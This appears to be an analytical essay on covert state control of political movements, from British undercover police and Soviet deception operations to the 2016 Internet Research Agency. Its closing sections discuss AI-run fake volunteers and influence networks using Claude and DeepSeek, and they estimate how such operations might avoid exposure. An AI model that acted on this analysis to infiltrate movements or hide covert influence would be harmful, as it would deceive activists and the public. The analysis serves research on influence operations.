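The first interim report of the Undercover Policing Inquiry (2023), which covers the squad up to 1982, gives far more detail. By the early 1970s the squad had about 12 officers in the field, typically for four years each. They won office easily. "Michael Scott" became membership secretary of a Young Liberals branch within a fortnight of the first meeting he is recorded as attending. Others became treasurers, which gave them names, addresses and bank details. "Phil Cooper" had a desk at the headquarters of the Socialist Workers Party, the largest Trotskyist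 group, and controlled the bank account of its Right to Work campaign.

One police officer, "Peter Collins", had infiltrated the Trotskyist Workers Revolutionary Party when, in 1975, the party sent him to infiltrate the far right. He then began reporting to the police on the National Front as well. The inquiry gives no sign that he directed either group.

Richard Clark, who called himself Rick Gibson, rose further. In 1974 he wrote to the Troops Out Movement, which wanted British soldiers to leave Northern Ireland, and offered to become active in south-east London. The movement had no branch there, so he and a student activist, Richard Chessum, founded one. Clark became the branch's secretary and later the movement's London organiser. Chessum remembered him as politically weak but hard-working, and said he got on with every faction.

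Clark had sexual relationships with at least two women activists, and probably four. Chessum suspected one of these relationships had won Clark a vote in a branch election, but accepted that chance might explain his rise. The inquiry found no proof that Clark used the relationships to advance. In 1976 members of Big Flame, a socialist group he wanted to join, looked into his background. They confronted him with the birth and death certificates of the child whose identity he had taken, and his managers withdrew him.

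Despite this effort, the squad produced little of the intelligence it existed to collect. The inquiry recovered about 2,600 reports from April 1975 to May 1978. About 1,400 concerned individuals and their private lives, while only about 200, or 8 per cent, discussed plans for events that might affect public order. Reports on public order are somewhat less likely to have survived, but the inquiry thought this made only a modest difference. It concluded that the results did not justify the methods, and that the squad would have closed quickly if the public had known about them.

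The best-known officer, Mark Kennedy, worked for the second unit. From 2003 he lived among environmental activists as Mark Stone. In 2010 his girlfriend found a passport in his real name, and friends confronted him that October. A trial of activists accused of planning to occupy a power station collapsed soon afterwards. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 20 others, finding that Kennedy had gone well beyond his authorisation and was arguably an agent provocateur.

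The inquiry has not yet examined Kennedy's unit and may never do so. The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* reports that the inquiry heard its last open evidence on the older squad in September 2026. It included an internal police report, probably from 2014 or 2015, that listed 24 allegations of sexual relationships against 19 officers. The inquiry has since identified seven more officers. Prosecutors were reviewing evidence in August 2026 against former officers who had deceived women into relationships, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026).

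In July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on the inquiry's structure and scope. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors’ Damning Report on State’s Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) calls this an attempted cover-up. The campaigners have a stake in the outcome, but they point to a real conflict of interest, because the Home Office funded the first squad and is under investigation. The inquiry's chair plans to publish a second interim report, without recommendations, in 2027 and then retire.

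### Agents who help the cause

Roman Malinovsky, a Bolshevik leader, shows how much an agent could help the party he spied on. He was the Okhrana's best-paid agent when he won a seat in the Russian parliament in 1912. He betrayed many comrades, but he also made effective speeches for the party and helped it publish a legal newspaper. Lenin argued in 1920 that Malinovsky had sent scores of good Bolsheviks to prison or death, but had also been forced to help educate tens of thousands of new ones.

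The police also wanted Malinovsky to keep the Bolsheviks separate from their Menshevik rivals, so that Russia's socialists would not unite. The split deepened, but Malinovsky's instructions can't show that he caused it, because Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, was already pushing for it for his own reasons.

An agent in a violent group might have to take part in violence to keep its members' trust. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) discuss Gary Thomas Rowe, an FBI informant in the Alabama Klan. In 1961 he warned the bureau that Klansmen would attack the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists who were challenging segregation on buses. He then joined in the beatings. British managers kept their officers out of the far right partly because they already had good sources there, and partly because they feared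 that an officer would have to commit violence to prove his credentials.

An agent's help can even make an offence possible. In 1971, Robert Hardy joined a group of Catholic anti-war activists in Camden, New Jersey, who had wanted to raid a draft board but had more or less given up on the idea. Working for the FBI, he supplied tools and taught them how to break in. He later testified for the defence that the raid would not have happened without him, and the jury acquitted the defendants. The FBI had probably steered the group into the raid, but the trial became a victory for the anti-war movement.

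Most help is less dramatic, and its value depends on whether someone else would have done the job. Clark's help in founding a new branch mattered more than the work of a branch treasurer, whom a large party can easily replace. Bob Lambert, a former squad officer, reportedly helped write a leaflet against McDonald's in the 1980s. The company sued two activists over it, and the trial, the longest in English history, made the leaflet famous.

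AI would make this kind of help cheap. An operator could fill an online movement with AI systems posing as volunteers, which would write leaflets, answer messages and keep the accounts. They might win trust quickly, and unlike human officers, they would not fall in love with a target or need a break from undercover work. But fifty of them could make a small movement far more effective, and the operator would then have to redirect it without losing the real members.

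### Control or mostly presence

It is easy to show that agents were present in movements in all three countries, and there is good evidence that they influenced some of them. Control is much rarer. Besides Gerasimov's account of 1906, the strongest Russian example is from 1883, when the police officer Georgy Sudeykin used an informant, Sergey Degayev, to run what remained of the terrorist group People's Will. For several months Sudeykin could decide which revolutionaries to arrest and which to leave in place. Then Degayev confessed to the group's exiled leaders, who spared him on condition that he help kill Sudeykin, which he did that December.

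Trevor Butler, a former manager of the British squad, told the inquiry that officers were allowed to take posts that gave them better information, but not posts that involved "direction setting and incitement". The inquiry found that some officers did help to set direction, in the Right to Work marches and in local branches, though in most of its examples they were carrying out plans that genuine members already supported. Small groups also broke up for internal reasons. In 1971 a member of a Maoist group correctly accused "Alex Sloan" of being a police informant. The group's leader privately agreed, but used the accusation against the member who had made it. The group split that June after the leader tried to expel his critics, while the officer just wanted to get out safely.

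The surviving records may understate how much British officers steered these movements. The inquiry relies heavily on intelligence reports that the police sent to the Security Service, and an officer writing one had more reason to describe what activists said than what he had urged them to do. The Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry* reports that the police destroyed some files before the inquiry began. Former activists can fill some gaps, as Chessum did, but few people can remember after forty years who first suggested an idea at a meeting.

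## How long the operations lasted and what exposed them

The people an operation deceives often work out the truth before the public does. One of General Wrangel's men called Yakushev a secret police stooge in 1922, five years before the Trust became a public scandal. The table below gives the number of years from the start of each operation to its public exposure. It leaves out A Just Russia because the Kremlin hardly hid its role there.

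| Operation | Years running | Years from start to public exposure | People who knew | What broke the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azef as a police informant | 1893–1908 | About 15 | His handlers and some senior officials; no count | A revolutionary journalist's research, which a former police director confirmed |
| Operation Trust | 1921/22–1927 | About 5 | Roughly half a dozen officials and agents at the core; total unknown | A defection that the secret police may have staged |
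| False WiN command | 1948–1952 | About 50 | About 100 officers by the end | Regime change, which opened the files |
| COINTELPRO | 1956–1971 | About 15 | Staff at FBI headquarters and in field offices; no count | Theft of files by activists |
| Marxist–Leninist Party of the Netherlands | 1968–about 1990 | About 35 | About 25 agents, plus the leader's family | A former officer's memoirs |
| Mark Kennedy among environmental activists | 2003–2010 | About 7 | His police managers; no count | His girlfriend's discovery of a passport |

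The number of people who knew is the least reliable column, even for the Dutch party, whose leader, Pieter Boevé, talked freely. Castle (2004), in *Confessions of a fake Marxist*, reports that seven or eight agents controlled the party and quotes Boevé's estimate of about 25 agents and 15 genuine members. Two weeks earlier, in Mail & Guardian's *Fake communist party scam fooled Mao Zedong* (2004), Boevé had put the genuine membership at a dozen at most. His wife and two sons also knew. The Dutch service shared what it learned with other Western agencies, and some of their officers may have guessed the source.

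The WiN entry may look odd because the Polish security service itself announced the end of its false command. On 27 December 1952 it released statements by two supposed underground leaders who said they were giving up. Głos Robotniczy (1952) printed the news under a headline about the capitulation of political bankrupts. As Frydrych-Dominiak points out, both men worked for the service, so the announcement was another deception. It reported the surrender of an underground whose command the police had invented, and the files that revealed this opened only at the end of the 1990s.

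The service had another reason to stop besides fear of exposure by the Americans. Frydrych-Dominiak writes that Moscow ordered the closure to keep the operation, which by then involved about 100 officers, from slipping out of control. Both reasons suggest that the operation had become harder to hide as it grew.

According to Jamestown Foundation's *Émigré Anti-Putin Opposition Risks Becoming Victim of a New Trust Operation*, the Soviets almost certainly exposed the Trust themselves. If so, its five-year run reflects how long the secret police found it useful, and they might have been able to keep it secret for longer.

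No rival service or court first revealed any of these operations to the public. Polish intelligence had good evidence against the Trust by 1926, but the public learned of the operation from Opperput. In Kennedy's case, activists had unmasked him before a trial collapsed. Former insiders mattered in two of the six cases, but neither was a troubled participant speaking out while an operation was running. Frits Hoekstra published his memoirs more than a decade after the Dutch party closed, and Alexei Lopukhin confirmed what an outsider had already worked out.

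### Grimes's model

People who doubt a conspiracy theory often say that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to quantify that intuition. He examined claims such as a faked moon landing and a suppressed cure for cancer, which by his count would need hundreds of thousands of participants.

The model starts with p, the chance that one insider gives the secret away in one year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know the secret, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this last quantity as a constant yearly rate of exposure. The chance L that the secret has come out after t years is then

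L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

To estimate p, he used three scandals. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then.

- The US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, PRISM, lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. With 30,000 people, the agency's whole staff, p comes to 4.09 in a million.
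- In the Tuskegee study, US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. Counting 25 years and 6,700 people gives 4.20 in a million.
- The FBI's forensic laboratory relied on unsound tests for about six years after one of its scientists, Frederic Whitehurst, began to complain. With 500 people, p is 245 in a million.

Grimes used the lowest figure, to favour the conspirators. With that figure, 1,000 insiders have about a 4 per cent chance of exposure over ten years, and ten insiders have about a 0.04 per cent chance. A conspiracy could keep the risk below 5 per cent with at most about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years, or 125 for a century.

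With the FBI figure, the same 1,000 insiders would have an 89 per cent chance of exposure within ten years, and the ten insiders 2.4 per cent. Because the main input varies sixty-fold, the model is of little use for a group of a few hundred. It is more informative at the extremes. Ten people are fairly unlikely to expose each other even at the high rate, while a plot of 400,000 would be exposed within about four years even at the low rate.

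The paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes used the same formula for conspiracies whose membership shrinks as participants die. In one of his examples, with 5,000 initial conspirators, the probability of exposure rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. A cumulative probability cannot fall, because exposure is permanent. Within a week, commenters in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) were arguing about the flaw, and one thought the author and editor were taking it too lightly.

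Five weeks after publication, Grimes issued a *Correction* (2016). The corrected version adds up the exposure rate over time:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds), where φ(s) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(s).

When the number of insiders stays constant, the integral equals t × φ and the corrected formula reduces to the original, so the figures above still hold. For a single event whose participants gradually die off, the correction puts the 5 per cent threshold at about 1,328 people over ten years, whereas the original put it at about 650 with no time limit.

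Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected form and describes the process as memoryless. This means that if the number of insiders stays constant, a twenty-year-old secret is as likely to come out next year as a new one. The archive cases give reasons to doubt that, because insiders retire and write memoirs, and regimes fall. The Dutch secret probably became much safer to tell after the Cold War.

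### What the critics say

Some of the criticism concerned how people used the paper. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noted that a speaker on the radio slot *Thought for the Day* had cited the paper as evidence for the resurrection of Christ. The most thorough critique of the argument itself is *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* by Hagen (2022), a philosopher who thinks people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence.

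Hagen objects first to the head counts. Most NSA employees had no way of knowing the scope of PRISM. If 300 people had known, and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, p would be a hundred times higher. When Grimes applies his model to the supposed moon-landing hoax, he counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA's programme in 1965, though Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough. Overestimating N in the calibration makes each insider look more discreet, and overestimating it in the application makes the alleged plot look more likely to be exposed, but these errors need not cancel out.

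Compartmentalization makes it even harder to count the people who could have exposed an operation. WiN's courier Adam Boryczka helped maintain the false command's links with the West but, according to Siewierski in *Kroków siedem do końca*, did not know he was part of a provocation. The communist authorities arrested him in 1954, sentenced him to death and released him in 1967. He did essential work for the operation but could not have leaked its secret. Grimes accepts that only people with adequate knowledge should be counted, and suggests that political conspiracies may differ from scientific ones in this respect.

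The philosopher M Dentith also objected that Grimes set out to measure leaks by conspirators, but none of his three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing they exposed. Snowden, for instance, discovered a programme that others had designed. Hagen partly accepts the objection but replies on Grimes's behalf that all three worked inside the institutions concerned, which made them more likely than strangers to find out. Even this looser description does not fit COINTELPRO, whose exposure began with a burglary by outsiders. Tuskegee is also unusual, because its researchers published their results in medical journals and the secrecy lay in what they did not tell the patients.

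In the model, any leak also ends the secret, but in practice people have to believe the leak. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions about the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King that never changed the official account. False confessions are common too, so he doesn't offer these as proof of a plot, and a true confession may have little effect for the same reason. Kutepov dismissed the Polish warnings about the Trust, and Azef's comrades at first dismissed Burtsev's warnings about him.

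Exposure may also come too late to matter. Hagen takes this point from another philosopher, David Coady, who argues that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. The Dutch party had closed before anyone revealed the operation behind it. Its agents had visited Beijing for two decades, and Boevé told Castle that the operation had made a profit because the Chinese paid in dollars.

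That party also provides a rough check on the model's numbers. With 25 insiders over 35 years, the chance of exposure is 0.4 per cent at the low leak rate and about 19 per cent at the high one. A single case cannot refute a probability, especially when we know of it only because the secret came out, but it shows that we should have little confidence in applying a leak rate from the NSA's staff to a small team of agents.

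### What changes when AI replaces staff

Dutch agents wrote every issue of *De Kommunist*, and one person could now produce such a paper with an AI model. Grimes's formula is a poor guide to how much this would help the operator. It shows a large gain because fewer people would know the secret, but it also implies that an operation run by an AI system without any human knowing (N = 0) would have no chance of ever being exposed.

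Replacing people with AI would not guarantee secrecy, because insiders are only one way for a secret to come out. An operation that uses AI also needs accounts, servers and a way to pay for them. An AI developer may hold records of the prompts, unless the operator uses an open-weight model, and a platform may hold records of the accounts. The people whom AI replaces would have left fewer records of this kind. Suppliers can notice something strange, or a court can order them to hand over what they have. The targets can also investigate, as the members of Big Flame did when they looked up Richard Clark's birth certificate.

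The exposure rate is the chance per year that a covert operation still running is publicly revealed. When the rates from separate sources are small, they add up to a total rate, λ, and the chance of remaining secret for t years is exp(−λt). The table gives two examples, in which all the rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| Source of exposure | Well-hidden operation, rate per year | Badly hidden operation, rate per year |
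|---|---|---|
| Human insiders | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Records held by AI developers, platforms and hosts | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Payments and suppliers | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Checks by targets, journalists and researchers | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | **0.10** | **0.50** |
| **Chance of staying secret for five years** | **61%** | **8%** |

Removing every human insider would raise the well-hidden operation's chance of staying secret from 61 to 64 per cent, and the badly hidden one's from 8 to 9 per cent. AI would make a bigger difference if human leaks were the main danger, as they may have been for the Polish service with its 100 officers. It could also make exposure more likely for an operator who replaces a few discreet employees with a commercial service that keeps logs.

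Running both sides of a conflict adds risk. If each side has an exposure rate of 0.1 a year and exposing either would expose the other, the combined rate is 0.2 and the chance of staying secret for five years falls to 37 per cent. This estimate leaves out technical signs linking the two sides, which would lower it further.

An operation's chance of avoiding exposure depends heavily on how long the operator needs it to last. Even at an exposure rate of 0.5 a year, it has an 88 per cent chance of lasting the three months of an election campaign, but an 8 per cent chance of lasting the five years a movement might need.

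These sums assume that the sources of exposure are independent and that their rates stay constant, but neither is true in real investigations. A suspicious member may alert a journalist, whose article leads a platform to search its records. An operator who notices the first enquiry may shut the operation down, as the Polish service did when it feared discovery.

### The operations nobody knows about

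The first table can include only operations that were eventually exposed. This selection bias affects Grimes's three scandals as much as the archive cases. Coady and Hagen both point out that nobody can give an example of a secret that has never leaked, however many exist.

To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that 100 well-hidden operations and 100 badly hidden ones start on the same day, with the rates of 0.1 and 0.5 used above. After five years, about 39 of the well-hidden operations and 92 of the badly hidden ones have been exposed. A historian who studies those 131 cases will find that 70 per cent were badly hidden, although the two kinds were equally common at the start. Of the 69 operations that remain secret, 61 are well hidden.

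The historian will also underestimate how long secrets last. If well-hidden operations are exposed at a rate of 0.1 per year, they stay secret for ten years on average. But those exposed within the first five years stayed secret for only about 2.3 years on average, because the slower cases have not yet come out.

Grimes conceded that using exposed conspiracies might have made his leak rate too high. He thought his generous staff counts more than made up for this, and added that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate has the same problem, because it is also an exposed case. The two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

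Failures are also easier to study because they leave angry victims, court files and parliamentary reports, while a quiet success may leave only one file that someone later destroys. Secret services partly offset this by publicising their successes. Richard Spence, whom Roth cites, found that Soviet officials promoted the Trust as a great success only from the 1960s, partly to improve the image of the security services. The record therefore over-represents operations that failed badly and those that secret services wanted to boast about, and probably includes too few of the ordinary ones that ended unnoticed.

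Some conclusions hold despite this. The Dutch party alone is enough to show that a small team can secretly run a political group for two decades and keep the secret even longer. Missing cases could only raise that maximum. They also wouldn't change the fact that the known secrets came out in a variety of ways, which rules out any model in which operations are exposed only by insiders who talk.

The historical record cannot show what share of controlled movements are exposed. It also does not establish that small teams keep secrets better, though that is plausible. COINTELPRO involved far more people than the Trust and stayed hidden about three times as long.

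The lack of an exposed case is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially for a new method. If an AI-run movement had begun two years ago with an exposure rate of 0.1 a year, there would be an 82 per cent chance that it was still secret. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance would be 37 per cent, so the lack of exposure would be stronger evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on how well platforms, developers and people in the movement can look for signs of such an operation.

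## Platform data: the Russian agency that ran both sides in 2016

In 2017 Facebook searched its records for political advertising with Russian links. It found that the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg, had been running pages for black activists, Texan secessionists, Muslims, gay-rights supporters and opponents of immigration. The agency is the best-measured case from before generative AI of a single operator working on opposing sides.

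Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin, funded the agency. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019) concludes that the agency acted at the Kremlin's direction. Much of the detail comes from special counsel Robert Mueller's 2018 indictment of 13 Russians, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces in full. None of the 13 has stood trial, but in 2023 Prigozhin said publicly that he had founded and run the agency.

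In 2015 the agency had about 400 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts. By July 2016, more than 80 of its employees worked on the United States. Its budget exceeded $1.25 million a month, which also paid for operations aimed at Russians and at other countries. Most of the effort went into free posts. Facebook advertising took only about $100,000 over two years, and about a quarter of those ads never reached anyone.

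Linvill and Warren (2018) sorted the agency's Twitter accounts into five types, including "left trolls" and "right trolls". Each type behaved consistently but very differently from the others, like parts in a factory system. Linvill noticed that the agency would tweet from its left-wing accounts one hour and its right-wing accounts the next. Later operators ran accounts with AI-written posts on both sides of Israeli politics.

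None of these groups opposed Russia, so this was not controlled opposition in the strict sense. The agency also favored one side. Before the election, its left-wing and right-wing accounts both attacked Hillary Clinton, but the right-wing accounts promoted Donald Trump, while the left-wing accounts promoted Bernie Sanders or Jill Stein and urged black users not to vote.

### Houston, 21 May 2016

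The agency used its Heart of Texas page to call a protest for noon outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston, to "Stop Islamification of Texas". It used its United Muslims of America page to call a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. The Texas Tribune (2017) reported the connection after Senator Richard Burr released the ads. According to the San Antonio Current, the protesters objected to the centre's new library, which they wrongly believed was publicly funded.

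A "spokesman" for Heart of Texas answered questions from the Houston Press by email days before the protest, but nobody from the group turned up. About a dozen protesters came, some with Confederate flags, and KHOU, a local television station, quoted an organiser who counted about 135 people on the other side. The two crowds shouted at each other, but there was no physical violence.

The agency spent $200 promoting both events, and nearly 15,000 people saw the ads, according to PolitiFact. That figure excludes the salaries of the staff who built the pages. Heart of Texas eventually had more than 250,000 followers, but only about a dozen people came to its protest.

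Researchers at the University of Texas interviewed counter-protesters, local organisers and journalists about that day. Hendrix (2021), in *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency*, reports that activists organised the counter-protest in response to the Heart of Texas page and used their existing networks to bring as many as 100 people. They came partly because they recognised known neo-Nazis among those planning to attend the Heart of Texas protest. Many other accounts treat the counter-protesters as followers of the agency's Muslim page.

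The interviewees had some reason to prefer an account in which nobody had duped them. But if they were right, the agency needed to mobilise only one side, because real opponents made up the other. This takes fewer resources than running both sides, but it gives the operator no control over the second group.

One counter-protester learned of the Russian role from a photograph on the front page of the *New York Times*. This person did not mind much, because opposing hateful people seemed worthwhile no matter who had called the event.

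### New York and the other rallies

On 12 November 2016, four days after the election, the agency organised two opposed rallies in New York. One of its groups asked people to show support for the president-elect, and another called a march titled "Trump is NOT my President". A week later the agency organised another anti-Trump rally in Charlotte, North Carolina.

The indictment gives no attendance figures for these events. *The Hill* reported in 2017 that thousands of people had joined the anti-Trump march in New York. That would make it by far the agency's largest event, but New Yorkers had been marching against Trump since the day after the election, and many would probably have protested that weekend anyway.

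Mueller's report for the U.S. Department of Justice describes how the agency usually arranged a rally. It announced the rally under a persona and sent private messages to the page's followers. It then picked an American from those who replied to act as coordinator, and the persona claimed to be busy or elsewhere in the country. The agency referred journalists to the coordinator, so a reporter who asked to meet the organiser would meet a real local activist.

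Facebook's figures for the agency's pages and events, most of which the Senate committee published, show how quickly the numbers shrink between seeing a post and acting on it:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| People who may have received the agency's content, 2015–2017 | 126 million |
| Users who followed its pages | 3.3 million |
| Users who engaged with posts about its events | 338,300 |
| Users who said they would attend an event | 62,500 |

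The last figure covers at least 130 events, an average of about 480 people each. Actual attendance was often far lower. Mueller's investigators identified dozens of rallies and found that some drew hundreds while others drew few or none.

From March 2016 the agency's budget included a line for paying activists. The Russian news outlet RBC estimated that the agency spent about 80,000 dollars to support 100 American activists, who organised around 40 protests. One woman received more than 1,000 dollars to attend two pro-Trump rallies dressed as Clinton in a prison uniform. Another activist received a similar amount in connection with several rallies for black social justice.

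### Where the accounts sat

Stewart, Arif and Starbird (2018), in *Examining Trolls and Polarization with a Retweet Network*, looked for the agency's accounts in the argument over Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards black Americans. They collected tweets about shootings during 2016 and kept those that also mentioned Black Lives Matter or a rival slogan, Blue Lives Matter or All Lives Matter.

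They used these tweets to build a network in which each point was an account and each line joined two accounts when one had retweeted the other. An algorithm then grouped accounts that retweeted one another more than they retweeted outsiders. It found two large clusters with few links between them. Accounts in one mostly supported Black Lives Matter and leaned left, while those in the other mostly opposed it and leaned right.

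The researchers compared the network with a list of 2,752 agency accounts that Twitter had given to Congress and found agency accounts in both clusters. Few retweets of these accounts crossed from one cluster to the other, so a typical user would have seen only the personas on their own side.

In a companion paper, *Acting the Part* (2018), the same team read the profiles and tweets of 29 agency accounts from the network. The accounts on the left posed as black activists and expressed pride, as well as anger at the police, while those on the right posed as patriotic conservatives and portrayed the movement as a threat. Freelon and Lokot (2020), in *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, likewise found that the agency had used racial and political identities to get into separate groups of real users.

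These studies are strong evidence that the agency was active on both sides. Retweets are much weaker evidence of influence, because people mostly share what they already agree with. The list covers only accounts that Twitter identified, which may have been the easier ones to find. Researchers have since used such lists to develop methods of detecting when the same operator controls several accounts.

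### Studies of effect

Two studies combined Twitter data with repeated surveys of the same people. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017* (Bail et al., 2020) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats twice, about a month apart, and found no substantial effect of interacting with the agency's accounts on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The people who interacted most were heavy Twitter users with a strong interest in politics, whose views were probably hard to shift. Only a few dozen respondents interacted with the accounts between the surveys, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

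Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election and its relationship to attitudes and voting behavior*. They surveyed 1,496 Twitter users during the campaign and examined the accounts those users followed to work out which of the agency's posts could have reached them. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and people who strongly identified as Republicans were exposed the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

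The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is strong evidence against the idea that the agency's tweets changed many votes. But both studies covered only Twitter. The agency's Instagram accounts drew 187 million likes, comments and other interactions, more than twice as many as its Facebook pages.

Surveys of ordinary users are also badly suited to detecting the effects that matter most for controlled opposition. An operator who wants to steer a movement needs to reach its organisers, and they are rare. If the agency recruited 100 activists among roughly 250 million American adults, a random sample of 1,496 people would contain on average 0.0006 of them. The studies' findings could therefore be correct for voters in general without covering anyone the agency recruited.

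A comparison of people who saw the agency's accounts with people who didn't could also miss the effect of news coverage. American news outlets quoted the agency's personas as ordinary citizens, and local television covered the Houston confrontation live. That coverage reached people who had never seen an agency account, and if it affected them as much as the people who had, the comparison would show no difference.

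The operation may have damaged trust most after it became public. In 2018 Facebook removed an event page for a protest against white nationalists in Washington because an agency persona had worked on it with several real groups. Andrew Batcher, a real organiser, complained that the removal "makes it look like we're Russian pawns". Once people know that fake activists exist, an operator can discredit real ones just by joining them, much as the FBI's use of informants made it easier to accuse innocent members of being informants.

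### How the agency was exposed

Former employees and leaked documents revealed the agency's existence years before anyone publicly identified its American pages. In June 2014 BuzzFeed reported on internal papers that hackers had released. The following year a former employee, Ludmila Savchuk, told the *New York Times Magazine* that managers gave staff a daily list of opinions and a quota of posts and comments. The agency responded to the early reports by deleting email accounts, but it continued operating.

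The Houston protest therefore took place almost a year after a major American magazine had described the organisation behind it, but nobody had yet shown that this organisation ran Heart of Texas. The people interviewed for the University of Texas study recalled that local journalists showed little interest in who had called the protest.

The agency had tried to hide its location. It connected through rented servers in the United States, so its logins appeared to come from there, and it opened PayPal accounts with stolen American identities. But according to the Senate committee, it paid for almost all of its Facebook ads in roubles.

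On 6 September 2017 Facebook announced that it had found about 470 connected accounts and pages and roughly 3,000 ads. The ads led the company to a much larger number of unpaid posts from the same accounts. Reporters were also searching, and the Houston Press credits the journalist Casey Michel with first discovering the link between Heart of Texas and Russian trolls.

Mueller's team could go further than either because it had legal powers. It used warrants to obtain the contents of accounts such as "Matt Skiber", a persona who recruited people for pro-Trump rallies. It also obtained an email in which an agency employee, Irina Kaverzina, told a relative that "the FBI busted our activity (not a joke)" and that she and her colleagues were covering their tracks.

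By then, the pages had been running for more than two years, including ten months after the election. The Senate committee relied largely on the platforms to find them and acknowledged that nobody knew the full extent of the operation.

### What the agency controlled

The agency steered some individuals. In May 2016 it persuaded an American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing a happy 55th birthday to "Dear Boss", three days before Prigozhin's birthday. It kept a spreadsheet of more than 100 people it had recruited through Instagram, with notes on what it had asked them to do. Some events, including the anti-Islam protest in Houston, would probably not have happened without the agency.

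Most of these were single tasks for people who already held the views in question. In a 2015 manual, the agency told staff to support movements opposed to the American government by creating communities or joining existing ones. Black Lives Matter and the Trump campaign had their own leaders and supporters, and there is little evidence that the agency decided what either did.

The agency's staff had a higher opinion of their work. One described opening a small bottle of champagne the morning after the election and declaring, "We made America great." But managers judged the staff by clicks and audience size, so the staff, like the FBI's field offices, had good reason to claim results.

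Americans sometimes influenced the agency in turn. In June 2016, a Texas activist who thought the agency's personas were fellow Americans advised them to concentrate on "purple states", where neither party had a secure majority. The agency's staff took the advice and began using the phrase themselves.

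## Observed operations that use AI

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency had more than 80 employees targeting the United States. In 2025 LKM Company, the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, used a single Claude account to help it aim political articles at readers on six continents. Anthropic made the case public in September 2026. The same month, news reports described an Israeli company whose AI-run accounts had posted both for and against the prime minister. The LKM and Israeli cases come closest to showing AI being used on both sides of a political conflict, though nobody ran a movement in either case.

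### LKM and its customers

LKM registered the sites' web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025 and gave the sites invented reporters. Claude rewrote real journalists' articles and returned them in a fixed format that let software publish them automatically. LKM added politics to some stories that originally had none. Others had nothing to do with the region where the new version appeared. The network published in about 20 languages, with about 127 articles per site.

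Anthropic believes the network's politics changed depending on who was paying. It could not identify the customers, though it saw signs that one or more had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region. The network's 318 articles about Congo mostly sided with the Congolese government. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, but it is less than 4 per cent of the articles counted. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

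Some of the output may have had a commercial purpose. LKM designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which can be worth money whatever a site's politics. An agency may also write for opposing camps because it has clients in both, without any plan for the conflict between them. The evidence shows that LKM supplied both camps, but not that it used them for a common aim.

Anthropic came across the account while investigating influence operations in the region. All the sites shared the same hosting setup, which kept the network cheap but also made it easy for investigators to connect the sites to one operator.

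### IntelEye and the Israeli election

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. According to *The Jerusalem Post*'s summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the company operated about 1,000 fake accounts ahead of an Israeli election. Its AI agents used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, and published posts both supporting and opposing Benjamin Netanyahu.

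IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, mainly disputes what the accounts were for. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to AI agents, and that only about 1,000 worked. The company says this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and that it does not run influence campaigns.

A researcher might post on both sides to test whether the model would argue any position, while an operator might do it to make a quarrel angrier. Users who saw the comments could not have told which purpose was behind them. A dated test plan, a warning to the platforms or a client's contract would be better evidence of the purpose than the posts.

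The AI agents left comments to boost engagement, but Sellek says they were not very successful. Sellek has a reason to play down the effect, but Israelinfo's *NYT*, another summary of the investigation, also calls the first operations of this kind crude.

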